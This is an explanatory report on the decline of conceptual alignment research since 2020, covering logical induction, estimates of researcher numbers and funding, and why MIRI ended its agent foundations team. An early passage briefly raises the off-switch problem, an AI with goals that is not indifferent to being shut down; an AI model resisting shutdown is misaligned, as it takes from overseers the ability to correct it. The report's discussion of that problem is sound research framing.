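# The decline of long-horizon conceptual alignment research since 2020

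## What is conceptual alignment research, and why does it have few milestones?

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Conceptual alignment research tackles that problem through definitions, arguments and proofs, with little or no experimentation on existing models. Researchers try to work out what a safe, aligned system would be before anyone has one to test, and they can go years without a publishable result. Agent foundations, the most mathematical branch, seeks a theory of how agents (systems that choose actions in pursuit of goals) reason, decide and hold goals. Since about 2020, several of the best-known groups in the field have closed or turned to other work.

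In experimental alignment research, a team trains an existing model in a new way or probes its behaviour, and measures what changes. In 2016 a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, assessed papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that had made agent foundations its main subject. The adviser gave double Q-learning as an example of the kind of progress they hoped to see. Q-learning, a popular method for training software by reward, systematically overestimates how favourable a situation is. Researchers understood the bias, devised double Q-learning to correct it, and found that the new method improved the performance of modern neural networks. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI*, replied for the institute and agreed that such research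 is a good place for effort. Anyone with the right software can check each of these steps, which makes this legible progress, meaning progress that an outsider without deep knowledge of the work can see and check, such as papers, benchmarks (standard tests that yield a score) or software.

Progress in conceptual research is harder to point to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, used the off switch as an example in an email that Soares appended to his replies. People joke that an AI should have an off switch and that holding it might be dangerous. For Yudkowsky, the first step is to see that there is an open problem behind the joke, which is how to give a system goals and still leave it indifferent to whether someone switches it off. The next is a solution on paper for a system with unlimited computing power. A version that works with real machine learning comes much later. Stuart Armstrong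 made the first formal proposal and got it wrong, but Yudkowsky still counted the attempt as a lot of progress, because a student who understands why it failed will not build the faulty version.

### A long project from start to finish: logical induction

The best-known result of agent foundations, an example of this work from start to finish, concerns a gap in probability theory. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the world, such as how an unseen coin landed, which can be resolved only by looking. It has no place for uncertainty about whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, when a person already has all the information needed and lacks only the time to compute the answer.

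*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a short argument for this. If a claim A implies a claim B, the laws of probability require B to be at least as probable as A. Suppose the digit really is a 7. A true mathematical statement follows from any other statement, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", and a perfect probabilistic reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Probability theory therefore fits only a reasoner who already knows all of mathematics. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of this problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950. They asked how a reasoner with limited time should assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not yet proved.

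The result is relevant to alignment because any very capable AI will presumably have to act on guesses about computations it cannot finish, including computations of its own code. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the result, gives a more everyday example. If a person makes a losing move at chess, software that infers people's wishes from their behaviour and models them as perfect reasoners will conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this mistake, the software's designers need a model of a reasoner who does not see every consequence of what they know.

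The answer takes the form of a market. Each day the reasoner posts prices for mathematical sentences and must buy and sell at those prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a probability of 50%. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process adds to a list of proved theorems, much as mathematicians might submit machine-checked proofs to a database. A trader is a program that reads the prices every day and places orders. It must be efficiently computable, which here means that its running time on day *n* grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*.

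Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents for ever, and a trader buys one share a day. Once the proof appears on the list, every share pays out a dollar, and the trader gains 50 cents a day without end. The most it could ever have lost is what it spent before the proof arrived. Garrabrant and colleagues call this exploitation, and they define it for the general case with a set of valuations:

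$$\Big\{\ \mathbb{W}\Big(\sum_{i\le n} T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})\Big)\ :\ n\in\mathbb{N}^+,\ \mathbb{W}\in\mathcal{PC}(D_n)\ \Big\}$$

Here $T_i(\overline{\mathbb{P}})$ stands for the trader's orders on day *i* at the prices $\overline{\mathbb{P}}$, $D_n$ is the list of theorems on day *n*, and $\mathcal{PC}(D_n)$ contains every "world" (an assignment of true or false to each sentence) that is consistent with that list under propositional logic. The set therefore contains every value the trader's holdings could have on each day, given the theorems proved by then. A trader exploits the prices if this set is bounded below but not above. Prices satisfy the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader can exploit them, and a reasoner with such prices is a logical inductor.

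The criterion weakens an older one. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti had defended probability theory by arguing that a rational person never accepts a "Dutch book", a set of bets that is sure to lose. Under de Finetti's version, a bookmaker who knows a single logical fact that the other party doesn't can exploit them, so only a logically omniscient person is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues restricted the bookmakers to efficient programs, which gives a standard that a limited reasoner can meet.

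A sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents" posed another obstacle. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and traders should buy; otherwise it is false and they should sell, so no price clears the market. The solution is to require every trader's orders to vary continuously with the prices, so that between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there must be a price at which it does neither.

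With that condition in place, Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that meets the criterion. Each day, it adds more of the efficient traders, each with a budget, to a single combined trader. It then searches for prices at which the combined trader can earn almost nothing. If any one efficient trader could exploit those prices, the combined trader could too, so none of them can.

Most of the proofs that follow show that if the reasoner lacked some good property, a trader could get rich by exploiting the lack. For example, if prices did not always settle, the price of some sentence could keep dropping below *p* − ε and rising above *p* + ε forever. A trader could then buy a share at each low and sell it at each high, making at least 2ε a round. Since it would never hold more than one share, it could make unlimited profit with limited risk. The criterion rules out such a trader,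 so the price must settle. (The full proof makes the buying and selling gradual, to keep the orders continuous.) Similar arguments show that the reasoner's beliefs become logically consistent in the limit, and that it gives a probability of about 10% to the claim that some far-off digit of π is a 7, if no efficient method can predict the digit. It also comes to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. Garrabrant and colleagues designed the algorithm only to be computable and to prevent any efficient trader from exploiting it, and ten other properties from the literature on good reasoning turned out to follow.

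The work took a little over three years. Scott Garrabrant began in 2013, before he had any contact with MIRI. He and Abram Demski, who belonged to the same local discussion group, spent months on a first proposal but abandoned it because learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability of B. In 2014 he set a narrower target, which he called the Benford test: the right algorithm should assign a probability of about 30% to the claim that a number far too large to compute starts with the digit 1, since about 30% of such numbers do. After half a year of failures, an ugly algorithm passed the test in March 2015, but its beliefs did not become consistent in the limit, and the method that achieved this could not pass the test. In February 2016, Garrabrant noticed that both requirements were special cases of one condition on gamblers. He and his colleague Jessica Taylor proved the core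 of the theory that day, and writing it up took another six months.

The algorithm is far too slow to use, and its guarantees hold only in the long run. No computer program can work out in general how long that run must be, because such a program could also decide which statements have proofs, which is impossible. Nor can anyone direct the algorithm to work on a chosen question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. The open problem that bears most on AI is how to reason about impossible suppositions. Before Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, a mathematician could sensibly say what would follow if it were false. Since the proof, strict logic allows only the answer that everything would follow. A similar problem arises for a deterministic program choosing among three actions. It will in fact output one of them, so supposing that it outputs another is supposing a contradiction. Garrabrant and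 colleagues could not guarantee that a logical inductor reasons well about such cases.

### Why there is little to show along the way

Before February 2016, Garrabrant could not have reported that the project was half done, because the question kept changing. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that it was unclear what would count as a satisfactory solution, so researchers listed properties that a good reasoner ought to have and looked for conflicts among them. They found some. For example, no computable method can both have beliefs that are consistent in the limit and become certain of a general claim as it checks all the instances. Finding such a conflict is progress, even though the result is that researchers have to drop a requirement.

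Such findings rarely become papers. Garrabrant's abandoned first proposal, for example, is recorded in a forum post. There was also no benchmark. The closest thing to one was the list of seventeen desirable properties in the 2016 paper, of which logical inductors satisfy twelve. That is a weak measure because the people who proposed the solution also compiled the list, though they took most of its entries from earlier authors.

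Some partial results were published, but outsiders could tell little from them. In 2016 Open Philanthropy had twelve anonymous reviewers, eight of them external, assess recent MIRI papers. Two of these papers were direct steps towards logical induction. One was about respecting logical relations between claims, and the other was about learning statistical patterns. One reviewer was not extremely impressed by the first, and another thought the second added very little to existing knowledge. Soares largely agreed, and wrote that neither paper was particularly compelling on its own. He was interested in the surprising fact that the simple methods for the two tasks did not combine. In its response to the grant decision, MIRI (2016) added that the papers had led directly to logical induction, by then complete but unpublished, and that their importance may have been hard to judge from the papers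 alone. The reviewers were probably right about the papers themselves, but they could not see the unpublished result that the papers had led to.

The theory gained recognition once it was finished. In *Stuff That's Happened*, the computer scientist Aaronson pointed his blog's readers to a "major 130-page paper" on a question they had often raised. Yudkowsky expected that even finished results would not always look impressive. He thought the techniques that end up in safe systems would have core ideas simple enough to state in three paragraphs, and that a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would find them obvious.

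Logical induction succeeded, but in January 2016 a failing project would have looked much the same from outside, with a few minor papers, some blog posts and a question that had changed several times. Funders of such work have to distinguish promising projects from failing ones on evidence like this.

### Who does the work, and who pays for it

*Logical Induction* came from five researchers at MIRI, which dropped its agent foundations team in 2024. MIRI's best-known academic counterparts were two institutes at the University of Oxford. The Future of Humanity Institute, which studied threats to humanity's long-term future, including AI, closed in 2024. The Global Priorities Institute, where philosophers and economists asked how to do the most good with limited resources, closed in 2025. Open Philanthropy is the funder this report discusses most. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned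 with the risks of powerful technologies, funded part of the work on logical induction.

Some grants pay for a specific project. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute invited proposals for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 to the programme. According to the *FLI 2016 Annual Report* (2017), the institute awarded $7.1 million to 37 teams, which had "already published scores of scientific papers". The institute thus presented legible progress as the sign of success. Other grants provide general support, which recipients can spend as they choose. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 on these terms in 2016, despite strong reservations about its research, and then gave it $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017). When a project's length is uncertain, the number of years such a grant covers can matter as much as the amount.

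A group with no legal body of its own can use fiscal sponsorship, in which an existing charity receives and administers its money. Open Philanthropy sent $100,000 over two years through MIRI to AI Impacts, a small group working on strategic questions about AI. A university post gives a researcher a salary and colleagues, and in return the university expects teaching and publications that specialists in an established field will recognise. Soares gave the poor fit between MIRI's problems and academia as one reason for working on them in a nonprofit.

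## How much has the work shrunk since 2020?

Closures alone don't show that the field has shrunk. When MIRI dropped its agent foundations team and Oxford's two institutes closed, the researchers could continue elsewhere, and other people could start new groups. Measuring the change requires a count, but most published counts cover all of AI safety, the wider field that tries to prevent harm from advanced AI and includes alignment. A figure for conceptual research has to be derived from those counts, and it varies considerably with the definition.

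### How the counts work

To count researchers, an analyst first chooses a definition of the work and lists every group and independent researcher who fits it. The analyst then estimates how many people work at each and converts the numbers into full-time equivalents (FTEs). One FTE is one person's full working year, so two half-time researchers count as one. To estimate funding, the analyst can use Form 990, the annual return that American nonprofits file with the IRS, and the grant databases that some funders publish.

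The most detailed headcount is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025). He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) worked on technical AI safety research and about 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy, up from his 2022 estimates of about 300 and 100. His technical list has 70 groups with 629 FTEs, or 67 groups with 604 FTEs after excluding three that have closed. He sized each group by looking at its team page, LinkedIn and its output, then making what he called an intuitive guess.

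Readers found mistakes in the list soon after McAleese posted it. One noticed that Apart Research appeared twice, with 10 FTEs in one row and 40 in the other, and he agreed to remove the duplicate. The technical table still gives a total of 645, although its rows add up to 629. The gap of 16 is small for a field of 600, but it is twice the number of people the table lists in agent foundations today. Another copy of the analysis has 489 non-technical FTEs instead of 500.

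Part-time work is hard to convert into full-time equivalents (FTEs). The 2023 edition of a yearly survey of the field, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, lists about 12 FTEs plus some 50 part-time volunteers for work on the inner workings of trained models at EleutherAI, a research collective that relies heavily on volunteers. Two years later McAleese put the whole organisation at 5 FTEs. Large companies are also hard to count because many of their staff work on safety only some of the time. McAleese counted 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind, while a reader thought the safety team there had more than 40 people.

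Team pages go out of date as well. When MIRI published its update for the end of 2024, a reader remarked that its team page looked old, and a new staff member confirmed that it was. Any method that relies on public pages also misses undisclosed research, and MIRI had kept its research private by default for years. The theory team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit in California, had no public output for 2023, so outsiders had little basis for estimating its size.

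The largest errors are in the estimates for earlier years. McAleese assumed that each group had its present size from the year it was founded, so his model counts 30 FTEs at Google DeepMind in every year since 2010. It gives about 50 FTEs in total for 2015. A reader who was around at the time would have guessed at most 30, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Another reader pointed out that he now had more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, compared with fewer than 50 in his 2022 analysis. Part of the increase arises because the older analysis assumed that each group grew steadily from one person. The rest comes from groups he had missed the first time. The same reader reasoned that if he was still missing groups at that rate, the true total for 2025 could be 50% to 100% higher than his.

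### The count under three definitions

The narrow definition covers agent foundations in MIRI's sense. McAleese lists four groups in this category: MIRI, with 10 FTEs until 2024; CORAL, mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's group, with 2; Dovetail Research, with 5; and Orthogonal, with 1.

A middle definition adds other theories of agency and alignment. ARC (4 FTEs) looks for formal explanations of what neural networks do. ACS in Prague (5) models how smaller agents combine into larger ones. Vincent Conitzer's laboratory (8) and the Center on Long-Term Risk (5) work on cooperation and conflict between AI systems, and Softmax (3) works on aligning many agents at once. McAleese classes the Center on Long-Term Risk as non-technical, but the 2023 survey lists it under theory, so this definition includes it.

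A broad definition also includes philosophy and mathematical theories of learning. Timaeus (8) uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to study how structure forms in a neural network during training. Simplex (2) studies the geometry of what networks represent. The British government's AI Security Institute also treats this kind of question as alignment research. The goal stated on the *Learning Theory* page of its Alignment Project is to understand how training shapes the way a system generalises to new situations. The closest entry to philosophy on McAleese's list is the Future of Humanity Institute, which had 10 FTEs until 2024.

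The table below sorts McAleese's figures this way. Each row includes the groups in the rows above it, and the percentages are shares of the bottom row.

| Definition | Groups added, with FTEs | 2020 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: agent foundations | MIRI to 2024 (10), CORAL (2), Dovetail from 2022 (5), Orthogonal from 2023 (1) | 12 (8%) | 18 (3%) | 8 (1%) |
| Middle: plus other theories of agency and alignment | Center on Long-Term Risk (5), ARC from 2021 (4), Conitzer's laboratory from 2022 (8), ACS from 2023 (5), Softmax from 2025 (3) | 17 (11%) | 40 (8%) | 33 (5%) |
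| Broad: plus theories of learning, and philosophy | Future of Humanity Institute to 2024 (10), Timaeus from 2023 (8), Simplex from 2024 (2) | 27 (17%) | 58 (11%) | 43 (7%) |
| All technical AI safety, plus the Center on Long-Term Risk | | 159 | 527 | 609 |

The newest headcounts date from 2025, so there is no figure for 2026.

Between 2020 and 2025 the narrow count fell by a third, from 12 to 8, while the middle count nearly doubled and the broad count rose by more than half. Whether conceptual alignment research has declined or grown since 2020 therefore depends on which count is used. All three counts are lower in 2025 than in 2023, and nearly all of that drop comes from MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, which together account for 20 FTEs.

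Conceptual research's share of the field fell under every definition, because the field nearly quadrupled. Agent foundations would have needed about 46 people in 2025 to keep its 2020 share of 8%. Most of the growth was in work on existing models. McAleese lists three organisations that test what AI systems can do (METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute), all starting in 2023. Together they have 100 FTEs, more than twice the broad count for conceptual research.

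The absolute numbers are not very reliable. The figure of 10 for MIRI is a single guess used for every year up to 2024, although MIRI began scaling back its alignment research in late 2020. If its team was larger than 10 in 2020, or smaller in 2023, the rise to 18 in the narrow row never happened and the decline started earlier. The 10 FTEs for the Future of Humanity Institute cover all its technical safety research, some of which was probably not conceptual. Without that institute, the broad count would run from 17 to 48 to 43, and two thirds of the fall since 2023 would disappear. The Global Priorities Institute is not on either of McAleese's lists, so its closure does not affect the numbers.

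Sorting the groups differently also changes the totals. Kosoy's programme is a mathematical theory of how agents learn, so CORAL could equally go in the broad row, which would reduce the narrow count from 10 to 6.

Adding independent researchers to the 2025 count would make the decline look smaller. McAleese's list has rows for two people who work alone but omits most such researchers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the latest edition of the yearly survey, names eight people in agent foundations. They include Abram Demski and Sam Eisenstat, both formerly at MIRI, and Thane Ruthenis, none of whom has a row on McAleese's list. If all three worked on agent foundations full time, the narrow count for 2025 would be 11, almost the same as in 2020. But the list also omits independents from 2020, so adding them only for 2025 would be unfair. The narrow count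 probably did fall, by a handful of people in a group that was never much larger than a dozen.

The evidence for a fall in share is much stronger. McAleese's method overstates the size of the early field, so the 2020 shares were probably higher than those in the table. He may also have missed many people in 2025, but unless they were mainly theorists, most of them would be in the larger branches of the field. He would have had to overlook about 38 people in agent foundations for it to have kept its share. Arb Research went through every post of the year on the Alignment Forum, the website where much of this work appears, and named eight people in agent foundations.

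### What the yearly surveys add

The Shallow reviews began in 2023 and cover the field by research programme, with a rough headcount for many entries. The 2023 review included any programme the reviewers had noticed that at least one person had recently worked on. They warned that the post probably contained more than ten inaccurate claims. For *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024), they spent about an hour on each entry and used only public information. For 2025 they spent about two hours on each. They say they try to include early and illegible research, but "in general we fail and mostly capture legible work on legible problems". The reviews will therefore tend to miss conceptual research more than other kinds.

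In 2023 the reviewers estimated FTEs for eleven theory programmes that fall roughly under the narrow and middle definitions, excluding cooperation between AI systems and three plans that are closer to engineering. The estimates add up to between 28 and 32 FTEs, including 2 for Kosoy's programme, 4 to 8 for the use of causal models to understand agents, and 3, with a question mark, for the programme of Orthogonal's founder, Tamsin Leake. The 2025 estimates for theory programmes add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs. Arb Research gave most of these programmes a range of 1 to 10, and gave no estimate for agent foundations. The total could therefore have halved or more than doubled between 2023 and 2025.

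The totals also include some double counting. The 2023 edition has two entries for ACS, each with 4 FTEs, and both name Jan Kulveit and Tomáš Gavenčiak. The 2025 edition lists Demski under agent foundations and under a programme on how an agent can modify itself and keep its goals, and it lists Eisenstat under agent foundations and under a theory of concepts. A researcher can reasonably work on two programmes, but adding up the entries counts that person twice.

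Tracking individual programmes over time would avoid some of these problems, but few last long enough under one name. One of the reviewers wrote in 2023 that the live research programmes had "changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. Only three theory programmes have the same name and a headcount in both editions, and for two of them the 2025 headcount is a range, 1 to 10. The third, Kosoy's, grew from 2 FTEs to 3.

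The two sources also differ on individual groups. The 2023 survey lists 15 FTEs at the Center on Long-Term Risk, while McAleese lists 5. Using the survey's figure for this group alone would raise the middle count for that year from 40 to 50. Their counts for Conitzer's laboratory are close, at 7 and 8.

### Funding for the field

Funding could be a check on the headcounts, but nobody divides it by type of research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, which McAleese last updated in January 2025, starts from three earlier estimates for AI safety as a whole. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, estimated about $9 million for 2017. The careers advice group 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grant database to estimate about $40 million for 2019, counting only money from the effective altruism movement. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated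 $10 million to $50 million for 2020.

For later years, McAleese went through the grant databases himself. In 2023, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) spent about $46 million on AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, funded mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, spent about $30 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, spent about $4.3 million, for a total of roughly $80 million. For 2024, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $63.6 million, $13.2 million and $4 million for the same three funds, or about $81 million. The total hardly changed, although Open Philanthropy's share grew considerably.

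Grant databases have their own traps:

- Funders give to each other. Open Philanthropy supplied about 40% of the Long-Term Future Fund's money in 2022, so McAleese left those grants out of Open Philanthropy's total in his chart. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of the field's funders, has a similar warning that the same money may appear in more than one row.
- A grant for several years appears in the year of the award. In 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $11 million over five years to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which makes 2021 look generous and the next four years lean.
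- Some grants never arrive. The FTX Future Fund, a charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised about $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. FTX went bankrupt that November, and McAleese warns that many of the grants may not have gone through.

Databases also leave out what companies spend on their own safety staff. McAleese estimated this at $32 million a year for four companies (range $19 million to $54 million). He multiplied the size of each safety team by a typical salary, then doubled the result to cover taxes, offices and computing. One commenter on his post counted $189 million from all sources in 2024, including $30 million from the Future of Life Institute that another commenter doubted the institute would spend. Estimates of the 2024 total therefore range from $81 million to $189 million, depending on what they include.

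None of these totals separates out conceptual research, so no funding figure fits any of the three definitions. The closest available figures are in the 2023 survey, which lists funding for some of the theory programmes. The amounts for five of the smaller programmes add up to about $1.2 million: $438,000 for Leake's, about $425,000 for ACS's theory of agents made of agents, $269,200 for a small team studying idealised goal-seeking systems, $60,300 for a formal account of what it means for people to lose power to AI, and $33,200 for work on how predictions can influence what they predict.

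Another entry, the Open Agency Architecture, has far more funding than all of these. It is a plan in which AI would help build a detailed simulation of the world, and formal proofs would then check that a system's actions respect what people want. The reviewers estimated its resources at very roughly £50 million, with the British state among its funders. Counting it as conceptual alignment research or leaving it out changes a funding total more than everything else in the survey's theory section. Its proofs fit the definition, but its simulation is a large engineering project. The reviewers guessed that five people worked on it, so the £50 million is probably money set aside for the future.

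### MIRI's spending

MIRI is the only group in the narrow definition with a published spending record for the whole period. From 2019 to 2023, its annual spending ranged from $5.4 million in 2022 to $7.7 million in 2020. At the end of 2024, it projected spending of $5.6 million for that year and expected to spend $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, though it was very uncertain about hiring.

MIRI's spending fell by about 30% from 2020 to 2022, in line with its decision to scale back alignment research. After that, spending no longer tracks the amount of research. MIRI ended its agent foundations team in 2024, yet it spent $5.6 million that year, slightly more than in 2022, when the team was still at work. It expected spending to rise in 2025 because of staff in communications and governance.

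The share of the money that went to research in any year is unknown because MIRI's summary covers the whole organisation. Form 990 separates a charity's programme spending from management and fundraising, but research and public communication both count as programmes, so a switch from one to the other can leave the programme total unchanged. The Oxford institutes have no such breakdown because they were parts of a university and filed no Form 990 of their own.

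MIRI's headcount is uncertain. McAleese found from its tax returns that total expenses were 1.6 times wages, so the $7.7 million suggests wages of about $4.8 million in 2020. That would pay about 32 people at $150,000 each, the salary he assumed for the London company Conjecture. This doesn't contradict his figure of 10 FTEs for agent foundations, because some of MIRI's staff were administrators and some worked on a separate project that MIRI kept private. But an outsider would have had to classify about 32 people correctly to arrive at his figure.

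The same check suggests that he has MIRI's present size wrong. His non-technical list gives MIRI 5 FTEs for advocacy in 2025, so a budget of $6.5 million would be $1.3 million per person. The list either omits most of the staff or was made before MIRI hired them.

Gifts are a worse measure of the work than spending. In 2021 an anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million in cryptocurrency, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave $4 million. Together the gifts equaled about two and a half years of MIRI's spending at the 2020 rate. MIRI was already cutting back its research that year, although the size of the gifts would suggest a boom in agent foundations.

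## Why did MIRI end its agent foundations team?

MIRI announced the end of the team in its newsletter of 14 June 2024. Scott Garrabrant and his colleagues would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had set up the team and "sponsored" it inside the organisation. MIRI (2024) explained that, as AI advanced, the two had become increasingly pessimistic that such work would yield significant results "within the relevant timeframes", and had moved on to other priorities. Their pessimism had begun several years earlier with a different research programme.

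### From outreach to mathematics

MIRI (2024) gave a short history of itself in its January 2024 strategy update. Yudkowsky founded the organisation in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that greater intelligence brings greater morality. He later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people interested in catastrophic risks and in better reasoning.

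Agent foundations became MIRI's main focus in 2013. That April MIRI (2013) announced that it would do less public outreach and shift its research towards the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name at the time for an aligned system. It had already handed its annual conference to another organisation and spun off its training in rationality. Institutes at Oxford and Cambridge were taking up outreach, with a prestige that MIRI couldn't match. Mathematics also attracted academics more easily than speculation about the future did, because mathematicians can enjoy a well-stated problem without thinking it matters to society. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it on its blog.

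The work was also cheap. A research workshop for four to eight people cost about $5,000, and the first, with four participants in November 2012, had produced a new probabilistic logic. MIRI's leaders knew that some of their questions, such as how to extrapolate human values, were too confused to state mathematically, but they hoped to eventually turn all of them into mathematical problems. In 2014 MIRI published its first research agenda, which gave agent foundations its name.

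### The engineering push of 2017

In December 2017 MIRI (2017) told donors that it would explore new research directions while continuing with agent foundations, and warned that most of what its researchers tried would not work. It planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. It expected its budget to grow from $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019, but it spent more than $5.4 million that year.

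Soares (2018), in *2018 Update*, described the new programme in general terms. Its most ambitious aim was to replace gradient descent, which trains modern machine learning models by adjusting their internal numbers little by little to reduce errors. Researchers can train a very capable system this way without understanding how it works. The MIRI team wanted an equally broadly applicable method that would produce systems people could understand from the start. They built software to test their intuitions, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. Soares didn't expect the results to compete with ordinary machine learning, and he guessed that most outsiders would find them only academically interesting.

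The purpose was the same as in agent foundations. Soares called it "deconfusion", by which he meant becoming able to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. At ten he was confused about how 8 plus infinity could still be infinity, but by twenty he had resolved this by learning concepts that Georg Cantor and later mathematicians had worked out. Logical induction excited him more because it left researchers a little less confused than because of any single theorem in the paper.

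He also explained why the leaders wanted a second programme. The only way they knew to speed up their earlier research was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician, whereas good engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to the new work. The next steps were also clearer in the new work, so new staff no longer had to share the founders' research taste so closely. The leaders were in a hurry too, because the speed of progress in machine learning alarmed many of them. Agent foundations remained a major focus in 2018, but MIRI's leaders were already looking for research that could go faster.

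### Private by default

In the same post, Soares announced that MIRI would keep most of its results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. He worried that a good theory of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI, and he illustrated the problem with two examples. Interval arithmetic, which replaces each rounded number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, shows how large the rounding errors could be but doesn't make anything faster, so its discoverer could safely publish it. Probability theory can't classify a picture by itself, but it was central to discovering the machine learning methods that can. Soares thought nobody could tell in advance which of the two a new insight would resemble.

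He had also noticed that researchers, himself included, shied away from ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely in closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared. Privacy also saved them from spending time explaining half-finished ideas to readers who, in his experience, misunderstood them anyway.

Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks: it would make recruiting harder, reduce feedback from other scientists, and give donors less evidence for judging MIRI's work. He wrote that these drawbacks had kept MIRI from adopting it years earlier, and that it had become workable partly because money was less of a constraint. The policy also makes it harder to explain what happened next. The 2017 programme left almost no public results, so the evidence for how it went is what MIRI's staff have said about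 it.

### "Largely failed"

Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) quoted Soares as saying that the unpublished research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main effort. He couldn't say whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory behind it was flawed. Part of the trouble was that the team was moving too slowly, given how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across most work) might arrive. He argued that it was therefore better to give up a slow project and try another. Some staff left, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments.

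Soares was writing about the search for an alternative to gradient descent, not about agent foundations. MIRI discussed its other research separately and named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. The first, Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, treats the boundary between an agent and its environment as something that depends on how an observer divides up the situation, whereas most models of an agent start from a fixed boundary. The second, infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, covers reasoners whose hypotheses may all be false. Some readers still took the announcement to mean that MIRI was giving up on agent foundations. A staff member corrected them, saying that MIRI was scaling back only the directions it had begun in 2017.

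The record for the next two years supports the correction. According to MIRI, the agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, although the leaders did not try to expand it.

The two programmes were still closely related. Soares had described the new work as "quite contiguous" with agent foundations, and had told readers that if logical induction didn't excite them, the new work probably wouldn't either. His 2020 complaint about slow progress also applied to any research that might need a decade, and in June 2024 MIRI gave essentially the same reason for ending the agent foundations team. MIRI's leaders had also hoped that the engineering programme would turn extra staff and money into faster progress. After it failed, the part of MIRI's original approach that remained was agent foundations, which they already thought was hard to speed up.

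### Regrouping, and the turn to the public

In 2021 and 2022 MIRI's leaders looked for a better plan. They supported both research programmes on a smaller scale, debated with other alignment researchers and published many views they had previously kept private, but they did not become more hopeful. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called the situation "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. A staff member who explained the leaders' view in this period said they thought the research was producing results, but too slowly to matter given when they expected AGI. Other senior researchers were involved in the judgement, but Soares's and Yudkowsky's opinions carried a lot of weight.

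MIRI's January 2024 update put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It described two changes in 2023. The first was the release of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI language models behind ChatGPT, which impressed some of MIRI's staff more than they had expected. If models built with known methods were this capable, developers might need few or no new ideas to reach AGI.

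The second was the public's response. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, and the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Malo Bourgon, who had taken over from Soares as chief executive, attended a Senate forum on AI that December. Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened it by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI had not expected this much interest at the start of the year.

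MIRI's leaders lost hope in the 2017 research two years before ChatGPT appeared, and Yudkowsky's bleak assessment also came before it. MIRI said the new models further reduced some staff members' hopes. In 2023, outreach became an alternative to research. MIRI had left outreach in 2013 to others who seemed better placed to do it, and in 2018 Soares still thought MIRI should do research because most people working on AI risk were doing outreach of some kind. By January 2024 the leaders thought even their new plan was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan they knew of.

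### What MIRI's own staff expected

In a footnote to the update, MIRI reported that it had polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023 on how soon they expected AGI. The median answer was 9 years. The mean was 14.6, but one answer of 52 years raised it a good deal.

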